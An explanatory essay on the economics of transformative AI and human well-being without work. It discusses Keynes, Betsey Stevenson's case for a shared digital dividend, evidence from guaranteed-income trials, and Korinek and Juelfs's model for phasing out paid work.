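# Meaning, purpose and well-being if advanced AI makes work unnecessary

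## The question the research agenda asks

Most adults in modern economies live on what they earn, and a full-time job takes up more of the waking week than almost anything else. A machine that did the same job for less money would take away both the wage and the daily occupation. Governments have long replaced lost wages through pensions and unemployment benefits, but they have much less experience replacing the other things a job provides, such as company and social standing, though some people get very little from work beyond the wage. Philosophers have asked for centuries how people should live if nobody had to work, a question economists have mostly left alone, though some have returned to it because of progress in AI.

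*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists human well-being as one of nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. The other eight are economic growth, innovation, income distribution, the concentration of decision-making power, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength for political ends), information flows, AI safety, and the transition to the new economy. Erik Brynjolfsson works at Stanford, Ajay Agrawal at the University of Toronto and Anton Korinek at the University of Virginia. Korinek also leads research at Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, according to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

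Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of an industrial revolution. The 2025 text defines this as total-factor productivity growing at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive. Total-factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, including labour and machines. If the historical average were 1% a year, to take a round figure, productivity would double in about 70 years. At 5%, it would double in about 14.

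The definition doesn't specify what the machines can do. It also doesn't require work to end, since productivity could grow at that pace while most people kept their jobs. The challenge on well-being concerns the more extreme case where machines can do essentially everything. The question is therefore conditional, and the US economy is still a long way from meeting the condition. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market so far.

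### Three versions of the agenda

The agenda followed a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024, and its earliest version is a draft from November 2024. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The paper mentions numerical thresholds that others had proposed, such as output growth of 30% a year, but doesn't adopt one.

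The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued the second version as a working paper in September 2025. In this version, "geoeconomics" replaced "geopolitics", and the transition, which the draft had treated as a theme running through all the other areas, became a separate challenge. The list of key questions grew from 16 to 21. The longer list, reproduced in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画* by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025), has two questions on meaning, up from one in the draft. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, published the third version in November 2026.

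The three economists also held a conference at Stanford in September 2025. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Brynjolfsson asked the contributors to "suspend disbelief", assume that the technology exists and work out the consequences for their own subject. Betsey Stevenson, a labour economist, took meaning as her subject.

### Keynes and the "economic problem"

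The challenge on well-being starts from *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930). He wrote it as the Great Depression was setting in, but looked a hundred years ahead. He expected compound growth to solve the "economic problem", his term for the struggle for subsistence, which he said had occupied humanity and every other living thing from the beginning. Technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year, and he predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher by about 2030 if there were no important wars and no large increase in population.

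That forecast works out to growth of roughly 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Keynes expected this ordinary rate to end the economic problem if it lasted long enough. Growth three times as fast would produce the same increase in about a third of the time.

Keynes expected "technological unemployment" on the way to a society where hardly anyone needed to work much. This unemployment arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he regarded it as a "temporary phase of maladjustment". Discussions of AI often confuse it with the society he expected to come after it. A person whom a machine puts out of work in 2027 lives among neighbours who still have jobs and expect others to have them, whereas Keynes's grandchildren would live among people who also had little need to work.

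Keynes still viewed that society with some "dread". He thought evolution had fitted people, with all their impulses, for solving the economic problem, and that success would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". His evidence was the behaviour of the rich, whom he called the "advance guard" of everyone else. He thought most of those with an independent income and no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" to make a life of it. This was his impression of his own social world, and he felt sure that people would use their freedom better with more experience. In the meantime, most would need some work to be content, so he proposed sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He called the use of this freedom man's "permanent problem", a line still quoted in writing on AI, such as The Daily Economy's *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI*.

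Keynes's income forecast has held up well, but full-time employees in rich countries still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. One reason, Basu (2024) argues in *What Keynes' Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong*, is that people, including the wealthy, compete for wealth and rank harder than Keynes expected. Keynes granted that the desire to be above others may have no limit, but he counted the economic problem as solved once people had met their absolute needs and preferred to spend their energies on something else. If Basu is right, most people do not reach that point merely by getting richer. Keynes imagined that people would stop working because they had enough, whereas advanced AI could end the demand for labour by doing the work more cheaply, whether or not people feel they have enough.

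### Four questions about meaning without work

Wladawsky-Berger finds four questions in the published text under the heading of meaning and well-being. They are very open, and it takes some analysis to see what an answer to each would look like.

What can economics contribute to the understanding of meaning in a world without work? Economists can estimate parts of the non-pecuniary value of work, for example from how much pay people give up to take a job they like better. This value covers everything good or bad that a job brings a worker apart from pay, such as structure, status, company, purpose or strain, and it can be negative overall. The simplest textbook model leaves it out and treats work as a burden that people bear only for pay. In that model, anyone who gets the same income without the job is better off, so a world without work is a problem only for people without income, and economics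 can contribute very little to the understanding of meaning.

It remains unclear how much meaning people would lose if work ended, and who would lose it. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), a Brookings Institution paper on the theory and the evidence, finds that the relationship between work and meaning is far less clear than people commonly suppose, and that it varies greatly among today's workers and across time. If so, an average over all workers is of limited use, because the end of work would be a loss to some and a relief to others, and policy would have to deal with both.

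Another question is how to analyse the production and distribution of non-monetary sources of fulfilment, such as friendship, skill and the feeling of being needed. These take time and other people to build up, and some people have far more of them than others. Some sources of fulfilment, especially rank, exist only because other people have less of them. Money is easier to redistribute. A basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no requirement to work, could replace a lost wage. A government cannot transfer a sense of purpose from one household to another, but it can change access to the activities in which people find purpose.

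In the 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss this at more length. They ask what education, creative pursuits, community life and leisure might contribute to structure and identity, whether AI could help create new sources of meaning, and how to value benefits that have no price. Elsewhere in the draft, they favour measuring the value of free digital goods with online choice experiments, in which researchers typically ask many people how much money they would accept to go without something for a while. This method works tolerably for a search engine, but it is much more doubtful that people can put a price on being needed.

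Another question in the agenda is what the ultimate objective is when machines can perform essentially all work. At present economic output serves as a rough stand-in for the good life, and a government that raises it can leave the rest to its citizens. Once output is abundant, someone has to decide what it is for. In the draft the final objective is social welfare, which on a utilitarian view depends on health, happiness and meaning as well as consumption. This is sensible, but it leaves open how to choose between these goods when they conflict. The NBER version's list of key questions, as himaginary gives it, includes a more practical question that was missing from the draft's list, which is what objectives people should direct transformative AI to help them maximise. An AI adviser built to raise its users' happiness and one built to raise their sense of purpose might well give different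 advice to a nurse of 58 who is deciding whether to retire.

The remaining question is whether work should keep its present importance in society. Economists have a stock way into this one. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary that shares its title with the draft, reasons that if the meaning people get from work is a purely private good, governments have no inherent reason to intervene. Those who value their work enough can carry on at low or even zero wages. The case for encouraging work has to rest on something more. Work might benefit other people in ways the wage does not reflect, for instance through social connections and political stability, or workers might systematically undervalue what it does for themselves. Even then, Korinek adds, it may become more efficient to build other institutions that supply the same benefits. (He and Megan Juelfs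 have put the reasoning into a formal model.)

The argument that people could carry on working unpaid depends heavily on the assumption that a job keeps its meaning when there is no longer demand for it. A baker who gets up at four because the town wants bread has a reason to work that a baker working for pleasure lacks when a machine next door bakes better. If being needed is part of what people value in work, carrying on unpaid will preserve less of that meaning than the argument implies.

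### Three measures of well-being

All four questions depend on what counts as well-being, and surveys measure at least three things under that name.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life. A typical question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Emotional well-being is how good or bad a person feels from day to day, so surveys ask about a specific recent period, as in "How happy did you feel yesterday?" Similar questions cover worry, sadness and anger. Meaning is the sense that one's life has purpose or worth. A survey might ask "How worthwhile are the things you do in your life?", again from 0 to 10. In its guidelines for official statistics, the OECD (2025) calls these life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia, and says that each captures a distinct facet of people's experience.

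One person can give very different answers to the three questions, as two invented examples show. A woman who is nursing her dying father slept badly and spent yesterday worrying, so she rates her happiness 3. She is sure that what she is doing is worthwhile and rates that 9, and she gives her life as a whole a 6. A man of 35 who lives on an inheritance had a pleasant day yesterday, as he does most days, and rates his happiness 8. He is fairly satisfied with his life and rates it 7, but after some thought he gives a 3 for whether the things he does are worthwhile.

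The man resembles the person Keynes worried about, yet a survey of only mood or satisfaction would show him doing well. A forecast that people would be happy without work may therefore be right about their mood and wrong about their sense of purpose, or the reverse. Applying evidence from one measure to another requires further argument.

### The puzzle of the retirees

In the 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the puzzle of why people who retire often become happier and more satisfied with their lives, while people who lose their jobs against their will tend to become less so. Neither group has paid work, so the lack of a job cannot by itself explain both results.

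The draft asks whether the difference comes from what society expects of each group, how secure their finances are, or whether they left work by choice. It also asks whether policy could give workers displaced by AI the things that make retirement pleasant. That depends largely on the explanation. If money is the main factor, a sufficiently generous basic income would help a lot. If social expectations matter most, the harm might fade once few people around them have jobs. If choice matters most, the problem would be harder to solve, because displaced workers did not choose to leave.

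Retirees are also older, and most have already had a career. Many chose to retire when they did because they expected to enjoy retirement, so their experience is uncertain evidence of what life would be like for a 20-year-old who never gets a first job.

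## The case for sharing income and widening social roles

The labour economist Betsey Stevenson thinks people could live well without work if societies prepared for it. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (2025), she argues that the income from advanced AI could make people more satisfied with their lives if everyone gets a share. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which she expects to outperform humans in intellectual tasks.) But she thinks income would do little for their sense of meaning, which comes from relationships and from roles such as parent, neighbour, mentor or volunteer, and that these roles would need more of the recognition that jobs get now.

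Decades of survey data support the claim about income. The claim about roles is more speculative because it depends on how societies adapt, and Stevenson supports it mainly with history.

### Income and life satisfaction

Stevenson begins with the Gallup World Poll, which covers most of the world's countries. In 2019–2021, countries' average life satisfaction had a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of GDP per person, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Within each of the 25 largest countries, richer households were also more satisfied than poorer ones, and the slope was similar across these countries. She finds no clear point at which extra income stops raising satisfaction, but says there may be one.

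Because satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, equal percentage increases in income raise satisfaction by the same amount. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 a year raises it as much as going from 80,000 to 160,000, which takes four times as much money. In both cases the natural logarithm of income rises by 0.69. The effect of economic growth on average satisfaction therefore depends on who gets the extra income. Suppose one person earns 20,000 and another 80,000, and their total income doubles to 200,000.

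| Division of the extra 100,000 | Incomes afterwards | Average gain in log income |
|---|---|---|
| Both incomes double | 40,000 and 160,000 | 0.69 |
| Each person gets 50,000 more | 70,000 and 130,000 | 0.87 |
| The richer person gets everything | 20,000 and 180,000 | 0.41 |

A recent European estimate helps convert these figures into points on a survey scale. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) compared 33 countries between 2006 and 2023 and found that a country with twice the GDP per person scored about 0.93 points higher on life satisfaction, out of 10. If the same relationship holds for individuals, splitting the extra money equally would raise average satisfaction by about 1.2 points, while giving it all to the richer person would raise it by about half a point.

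The gains from AI may not spread quickly. According to Stevenson, British output per head rose between 1760 and 1840 while real wages barely moved. A typical worker born when the new machines arrived had finished working before they made people like him better off.

Stevenson would tax the use of data and the profits of the most successful AI firms, and pay the money out to everyone as a "digital dividend", according to *Stevenson: Society must address inevitable shift* (2026), a news item from the Ford School, the policy school in Michigan where she teaches. Her model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which gives residents a yearly share of the state's oil revenue. In an essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford collection published in December 2025, she argued that AI can improve well-being only with a "fair and stable distribution of income". Most governments would find such a dividend harder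 to fund than Alaska does, because oil companies can't move the oil fields, while AI profits cross borders easily and many countries have no large AI firm to tax.

### Comparison with other people

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that Americans had become much richer without becoming clearly more satisfied. One explanation is that people judge their income against other people's. If so, a pay rise feels good largely because others didn't get one, and growth that raises everyone's income adds much less to satisfaction than we would expect from surveys comparing rich and poor people.

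Suppose half of income's effect comes from comparison with the average and half from what the money buys. Someone whose income alone doubles still gains the full 0.69. If everyone's income doubles, each person gains only 0.35, because nobody moves ahead of anyone else. In the two-person example, the average gain from splitting the extra money equally falls from 0.87 to 0.52. If the richer person gets everything, the average gain falls from 0.41 to 0.06, because the poorer person has the same income as before but is further behind. Easterlin's view therefore weakens the case for growth but strengthens the case for sharing it.

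That result depends on people caring about how far behind they are, but they may care only about how many people are ahead of them. To find out which, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, used Gallup data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Income and rank are nearly impossible to separate within a single country, where the correlation between them averages 0.97. Comparing countries makes it easier to separate them, because the same income can put a household near the top in one country and near the bottom in another.

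In a model that included both income rank and absolute income, moving from the bottom to the top of the national ranking was associated with a rise of 0.97 points in life satisfaction. Absolute income had no statistically significant independent link to life satisfaction. In most countries, the size of the income gap with richer people made no clear difference either.

The finding about absolute income depends on which features of each country are held constant. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues controlled for several, including health spending per person, and absolute income became significant when they left these out. Better hospitals are one of the main things a rich country buys, so holding health spending constant removes part of the benefit of being rich. The link with rank also disappeared when they adjusted household income for the number of people living on it. The data are observational,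 so the links may exist because satisfied people go on to earn more.

Still, if rank matters even half as much as this, status will stay scarce however much AI produces, because only one household in ten can be in the top tenth. A dividend that adds the same amount to every income leaves the order unchanged, and without jobs people would lose the most common way of moving up. They might compete over something else, such as looks, followers or a house with a view. More encouragingly for Stevenson, the link between rank and satisfaction was about 80% smaller in the countries with the highest civic engagement, meaning willingness to volunteer and help others. People who are known for something locally may care less about their national rank, though countries where people volunteer a lot also differ from others in many other ways.

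The evidence on growth over time is mixed. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that satisfaction and emotional well-being were generally higher when a country was richer than its own average for the period, but this pattern was absent or reversed in several rich countries, including Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. They also cite Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor, who found no significant link between long-run growth and happiness in ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018. Easterlin and O'Connor attributed greater happiness to generous welfare states instead. Doubling everyone's income would probably bring less than the full 0.69 gain, but some gain seems likely.

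### Whether money stops helping

Advanced AI might also push incomes past a point where more money makes no difference to well-being, but whether such a point exists is disputed. An influential finding put it at about $75,000 a year for emotional well-being. Matthew Killingsworth challenged that finding in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021). He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans as they went about their day, and found that both mood and life satisfaction kept rising with the logarithm of income.

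Later work by Killingsworth and colleagues supported this for everyone except the unhappiest people, but it assumed in advance that any break would come at $100,000. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, instead estimated the break from the data and found that emotional well-being was flat above roughly $200,000. He calls this "some evidence" and asks for more research. Life satisfaction seems to keep rising with income. Killingsworth has since compared ordinary workers with millionaires and members of the Forbes 400 list, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* gives average satisfaction as just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the very rich. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, researchers used algorithms to estimate the shape of the relationship between income and well-being in German, British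 and Gallup data, and the result followed the logarithmic curve.

Satiation is therefore a fairly distant worry, since a household on $80,000 would still be below Bennedsen's threshold after its income doubled. A more immediate problem is that the people in Killingsworth's main sample had jobs. People who earn more also tend to have more freedom and respect at work, so some of the difference in well-being between high and low earners comes from their jobs, and a dividend would provide only the money.

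### A trial of money without a job attached

Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that money is enough even for happiness. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, she cites one of the largest American trials of a guaranteed income, which Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Income Affect Health?*

The trial covered 3,000 adults in Illinois and Texas, aged 21 to 40 when they were recruited, with household incomes up to three times the federal poverty line. For three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 participants chosen by lottery got $1,000 a month with no conditions. The other 2,000 got $50 a month. Average household income at the start was about $30,000 a year, so the larger payment added roughly 40%.

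In the first year, people on $1,000 a month reported less stress than those on $50, by almost a tenth of a standard deviation. They also had less trouble affording food. By the second year the difference in stress had gone, and in the third the $1,000 group reported slightly more stress, if anything. Over the whole period, with more weight on the later years, Miller and colleagues can rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, which is tiny. Before the payments began, participants with higher incomes had clearly better mental health, and the trial shows that income can't have caused all of that difference.

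It is less clear why the gains faded. Recipients took on higher rents and larger monthly debt payments, which may have become a worry as the end of the money approached. They may also have got used to the extra money. Adaptation is another standard explanation of Easterlin's finding, but it is often incomplete. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* mentions unemployment and marriage as events that can change well-being permanently. Comparison with others doesn't help to explain the result, because recipients had moved ahead of neighbours who got nothing, an advantage that a universal dividend would not give them.

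The trial is a weaker test of Stevenson's proposal than Marinescu's use of it implies. The payments were temporary, and they added to people's earnings instead of replacing a lost wage. The trial measured stress, distress, anxiety and depression, which are closest to emotional well-being, whereas Stevenson's claim is about life satisfaction. Results also differ between trials. In *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), a trial among Black women in Georgia, recipients still reported less mental distress and better sleep after two years. But the larger trial is a reason to doubt that a monthly payment would make people calmer or more cheerful for long.

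### Income and meaning

Stevenson doesn't expect income to supply meaning. When Gallup asked people in 132 countries, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?", those in poor countries were more likely to say yes. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this link disappears once they account for how religious each country is. Answers to other questions that Stevenson groups with meaning, such as whether people felt proud of something they did yesterday, have little relationship with GDP.

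She also draws on Japan, where *ikigai* is an everyday word for what makes life worth living, which can be a family, a faith, a craft or a hobby as well as a job. In 2024 the government began asking people to rate their *ikigai* from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes reported slightly more of it, but the link was much weaker than the one between income and life satisfaction. Volunteer work and community life mattered much more than income.

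These correlations can't show what causes what. People who already feel that life is worth living may be more likely to join the neighbourhood association, in which case getting everyone else to join would do less than the survey suggests. Finding more meaning in poor countries is also little evidence of what would happen if work went away, because people there work too, often because they have no choice. A Ford School article nonetheless presents the negative link between purpose and GDP as support for what Stevenson told an audience in December 2025, that work is not what gives most American workers meaning.

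Her evidence about jobs themselves is more relevant, and it differs between groups of workers. Skilled workers tend to find more meaning in their work, while one study she cites found that lower-income workers felt a greater sense of purpose after they retired. The professionals whose tasks AI is learning to do would then have the most meaning to lose.

### The precedent of household appliances

Stevenson's main historical case is the American home in the twentieth century. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed a great deal of hard labour, but at first housewives spent the time saved on meeting higher standards, with cleaner floors, whiter sheets and more elaborate meals. Mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965, more than mothers and fathers together spent on it by the early 2010s.

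Much of this housework was no longer necessary, and many women sensed this. In 1963 the writer Betty Friedan called their unhappiness the "problem that has no name". She wanted women to use the freed time for education, civic life, creative work and, for many, a paid job, rather than go back to beating rugs by hand. Over the century the share of women who were in the labour force rose from under a third to about 60%.

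Stevenson expects AI to follow a similar course in offices. Employers will first demand more reports, produced faster and better polished, and workers will get time back only later. Meanwhile, people who took pride in a scarce skill may start to feel superfluous. This part of the analogy seems plausible for the transition, when most people still have jobs.

It is much less convincing as a guide to what comes afterwards. Paid work was one of the new roles, and probably the most important one. It gave women their own money and a standing outside the home, and employers wanted to hire them. If machines can do essentially everything, people who leave office work won't have another sector to move into. The rest of Friedan's list would still be available, but education would also lose some of its point if it no longer led to a job.

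The same difficulty affects another of Stevenson's examples. When American farms needed fewer workers in the early twentieth century, many teenagers went to high school, which gave them a respected role without a wage. This shows that a society can invent such a role, but everyone knew that the pupils were preparing for work.

Stevenson finds a way around this in the work of Germaine Greer, the Australian feminist. Greer complained that women had replaced one narrow measure of worth, the perfect home, with another, the successful career. She wanted society to stop valuing people by their productivity. Stevenson finds some support for this in the lives of women before household appliances, who found dignity and purpose in family, neighbours and congregations even though the law kept many of them out of paid work. But their families also badly needed their work, and children went hungry and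 dirty if their mothers stopped. Their example shows that meaning doesn't require a wage, but not that it survives when nobody needs what a person does.

There is also a practical obstacle, because the roles Stevenson hopes will take over from jobs have, for some people at least, depended on having a job. She observes that men who lost steady work in recent decades often also withdrew from their roles as partners, fathers, neighbours and volunteers.

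### Norms and incentives

Marinescu sees a warning in what happened to women after household appliances became common. Their economic position improved over several decades, yet reported life satisfaction fell among both working and stay-at-home mothers, which suggests that jobs were not the cause. Marinescu suspects that norms changed and women now felt they had to "have it all", with a successful career and a successful family. This explanation fits the pattern but is hard to prove because so much else changed in those years. If she is right, a shift in expectations can undo the benefit of a higher income, and a society that no longer needed work but still looked down on people without it could lose much of what it had gained.

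Marinescu agrees with Stevenson that people can find *ikigai* outside a career. Her example is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets for a living. He takes pride in his work, listens to old cassettes and photographs trees. She argues that the meaning comes from his attitude and not from the particular task. He is an odd example for a world without work, though, because he has a paid job that needs doing.

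Marinescu's most useful point is about incentives. A wage leads people to do something that others value even when they don't feel like it, and it usually brings them together at a fixed time. No comparable mechanism leads people to their *ikigai*. Someone with a good dividend and plenty of free time can put off joining a choir for years. Stevenson wants societies to recognise and fund unpaid roles and to give people shared free time. This would help, but she doesn't explain what would get a reluctant person to start. The incentives may even favour staying at home. Marinescu notes that AI can capture people's attention for profit, which would give companies a financial reason to keep people on the sofa, and a choir has no similar incentive to recruit them.

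## The case for phasing out paid work

A wage gets reluctant people out of the house, but it also keeps many people in jobs they would rather leave. Korinek and Juelfs argue in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022) that if machines can produce most of what everyone needs, those jobs waste people's time. They would phase out paid work as machines improve, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs, and eventually pay everyone a basic income. People who love their work could keep doing it.

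Their case rests on a small mathematical model of what would be best for people, whether or not a government could bring it about.

### When it is better not to work

In the model, a person's well-being depends on consumption and free time:

U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ)

Here c is consumption, c₀ is the minimum a person needs to stay alive, and ℓ is the share of available time spent working, which leaves 1 − ℓ as leisure. The functions u and v convert consumption and leisure into well-being, both with diminishing returns. Consumption equals wℓ + T, where w is the person's productivity (what they would produce by working all the time) and T is income they get without working, such as dividends or a government payment.

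Someone whose w and T add up to less than c₀ will perish, even by working all the time. People who can survive work out of need if T doesn't cover subsistence. If T does cover it, they work by choice, but only if their productivity is above a threshold:

w̄ = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

The numerator is the value of the first bit of free time people would give up to work. The denominator is the value of a little more consumption to someone living on T alone. The richer people already are, the less they gain from extra consumption, so the more they would have to produce for work to be worthwhile.

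Suppose subsistence takes 10, u = ln(c − 10) and v = ln(1 − ℓ). The threshold is then T − 10, which is 10 for someone with a non-labour income of 20 and 50 for someone with 60. A woman with a productivity of 30 would work two-thirds of the time if she had no other income, a third of the time if she had 20, and not at all if she had 40 or more. With a non-labour income of 20, she earns another 10 from her job, but a payment of about 3.3 would make up for losing it, because she would also get her time back.

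AI that drives wages down therefore needn't make people worse off, as long as their other income rises enough. Few people now have much income besides wages. Korinek and Juelfs note that the median American family's net worth covers only about two years of income. If labour became nearly worthless and nobody redistributed anything, most families would use up their savings and then have nothing to live on.

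### Who should stop first

Korinek and Juelfs next imagine a utilitarian planner, who cares equally about everyone's well-being and can assign work and income. Because extra consumption is worth most to whoever has least, the planner gives everyone the same income. The planner assigns work to the people who produce most.

Suppose one person can produce 10 by working full time, another can produce 40, and machines produce 40 by themselves. In the logarithmic example, the planner has the more productive person work half the time, which adds 20, and gives each person 30 to live on. The other person doesn't work, because both value free time equally and the more productive person produces four times as much per hour. Once the machines produce 100, the planner has neither person work.

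The less productive person is better off under this plan, with the same income and more leisure. Many existing welfare systems instead push people with poor prospects into work. But no government could simply carry out the plan, because a talented surgeon would benefit from hiding her talent. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that their benchmark ignores such incentives.

In the model so far, work is purely a burden. Korinek and Juelfs add work amenities, the economists' term for a job's non-monetary benefits. These contribute x(αℓ) to well-being, where α measures how much a person benefits from working, apart from pay, and is negative for someone whose job is mostly strain.

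If amenity utility is ln(1 + αℓ), starting work is worthwhile when w/(T − 10) + α is greater than 1. Suppose non-labour income, T, is 60. For a worker whose productivity, w, is 20, the first term is 0.4, so she should work if her α exceeds 0.6. A worker with zero productivity should work if his α exceeds 1. In the general model, the cut-off for a worker with zero productivity is v′(1)/x′(0), above which the pleasure of a first bit of work outweighs the loss of leisure.

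People above that cut-off should never stop working altogether, however rich society becomes. In the example, someone with an α of 2 should spend a quarter of her time at work even if she produces nothing that anyone would pay for. The planner therefore releases people with low productivity and low job satisfaction from work first.

It is hard to say how many people are above the cut-off. Korinek and Juelfs cite Gallup's finding that nearly 85% of employees worldwide, and 65% in the United States, are not engaged at work. They take this to suggest that most workers would give up their jobs for less than their wage. Survey data on engagement is weak evidence for that, because a bored clerk may still depend on the job for company and a reason to get up, and may not realise it until the job has gone.

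### When people misjudge what work is worth

The clerk's mistake involves an internality, an effect of work on the worker's own well-being that the worker misjudges when deciding whether to work. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of a lonely person who spends the days aimlessly but would be happier with a regular schedule and colleagues. Internalities can also be negative, as for someone who believes work is essential to his happiness but would be happier spending more time with his family.

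An externality is an effect on other people that the wage doesn't reflect. Korinek's examples, social connections and political stability, are positive. But work also adds to rush-hour traffic, and a person who works harder to gain status lowers someone else's rank. If income rank matters as much to life satisfaction as the Gallup data suggest, this last harm could be large.

Because of these effects, people may work too little or too much even by the planner's standards. The planner can correct this by adding a subsidy to the wage:

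s = [ᾱx̄′(ā) + αx′(a) − α̂x′(â)] / u′(c)

The first term in the brackets is the benefit to everyone else of a little more work by this person. The other two terms are that extra work's true benefit to the worker minus the benefit the worker expects. Dividing by u′(c), the value of a little more consumption, converts the total into money. If the total in the brackets is negative, the subsidy becomes a tax on work.

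Suppose a woman has a non-labour income of 60 and a productivity of 20. A job would give her an α of 0.5, but she expects only 0.3, and her work would also be worth 0.2 to other people. She values the job at 0.7, which is 0.4 from her wage plus the 0.3 she expects, and stays at home. The planner values it at 1.1, the sum of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and concludes that she should take it. The benefits she leaves out come to 0.4, and a unit of income is worth 1/50 to her, so a subsidy of 0.4 divided by 1/50, or 20, would persuade her to work. That is as much as her wage. For someone consuming 20, the same benefits would justify a subsidy of 4. As people get richer, the case for work depends less on output and more on benefits like these.

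Korinek and Juelfs doubt that a government could use the formula well. People disagree about which benefits work brings, and a subsidy based on one group's opinion would impose that group's way of life on everyone else. And if lonely people need company and a timetable, a job is only one way to provide them.

### A basic income without conditions

For these reasons, Korinek and Juelfs prefer an unconditional basic income to benefits that require work or community service. Unlike benefits that people lose when they start earning, it also doesn't discourage work. Some recipients would quit their jobs, but Korinek and Juelfs don't consider this inefficient if those people had been working only because they needed the money.

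They also expect the payments to help people who keep their jobs. Workers with another income can turn down bad offers, so employers have to raise wages or make the work more pleasant.

They would start with a small payment tied to the part of national income that doesn't come from labour, so that it grew automatically as machines took over more work. When they wrote, paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all federal revenue, and benefits for people in need were a better use of limited money. During the transition, they would accept public support for jobs for those who want them. In the long run, they hope societies will come to see the end of work as a well-earned retirement.

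### Jobs that people keep for humans

Some paid work might survive because people want a human to do it, even though a machine could do it better and more cheaply. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Under certain assumptions, enough of these jobs could keep wages above subsistence.

A preference for human workers can preserve jobs only if people can tell humans from machines, which may be hard if a robot priest can make a few deliberate mistakes. People must also still prefer a human when the machine has a better record. That is easy to imagine for a priest, but a defendant might well choose an artificial judge known to be fairer. Finally, people must have enough income to pay for human services.

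Chess offers some evidence for this preference. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Daniel Susskind observes in *What will remain for people to do* that the human game has since become more popular than ever. People like to watch other people push their limits. But millions of fans can follow the same few grandmasters, so a popular game doesn't need many professionals.

Susskind also invokes comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. Similarly, people could specialise in the tasks where they lag least behind machines. Korinek and Juelfs reply that trade theory assumes the workers exist, whether or not their wages cover the cost of keeping them alive. Susskind agrees that the remaining work may not pay a living wage. With a basic income it wouldn't have to, so the two proposals work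 better together than separately.

### Whether free time would be worth having

John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, identifies two ways automation could make free time less valuable, and Marinescu draws on both in her comments on Stevenson. The severance problem is that automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world, which leaves them with less sense of achievement. The agency problem is that automation takes away chances to contribute something of value to others or to exercise virtues such as courage and generosity.

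The severance problem exposes a gap in Korinek and Juelfs's model, which treats productivity and amenities as independent. A nurse's α might be 1.2 while her patients depend on her and fall to 0.7 once a machine does the job better. According to the model, she would then be right to stop working, but a payment based on her old wage wouldn't cover everything she had lost.

Marinescu links both problems closely to the loss of work, but in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) Danaher argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. Keeping a job doesn't protect people from the threats he describes, because they come from the automation of life in general, which also distracts and manipulates people and makes the world harder to understand. Danaher and Nyholm argue that AI also threatens achievement at work, where it assists people as well as replacing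 them. A radiologist who spends the day approving a machine's diagnoses still has a salary and colleagues, but can take little credit for the result.

Danaher argues against work in a chapter from the same year, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*. He accepts that many people like their jobs, but objects to a system in which it makes sense for each person to take a job, yet the combined result is insecurity, inequality and too much power for employers. He expects technology to make this worse. His alternative requires a basic income or something similar, because people can't pursue their own idea of a good life if they are destitute.

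He also sees a paradox in it. Automation powerful enough to end unpleasant work would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which are among the things people might have hoped to do with their freedom. He earlier proposed enhancing people with technology so that they could keep up. He now thinks this may be impossible, or may succeed so well that everyone ends up back at work.

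Instead he would leave these tasks largely to machines, while people devoted themselves to family, friends and games. He uses "games" in a wide sense, following the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined them roughly as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A carpenter who makes a table by hand when a factory could do it faster is already close to playing one. Players gain real skills and friendships even though the outcome of a game doesn't matter to the wider world.

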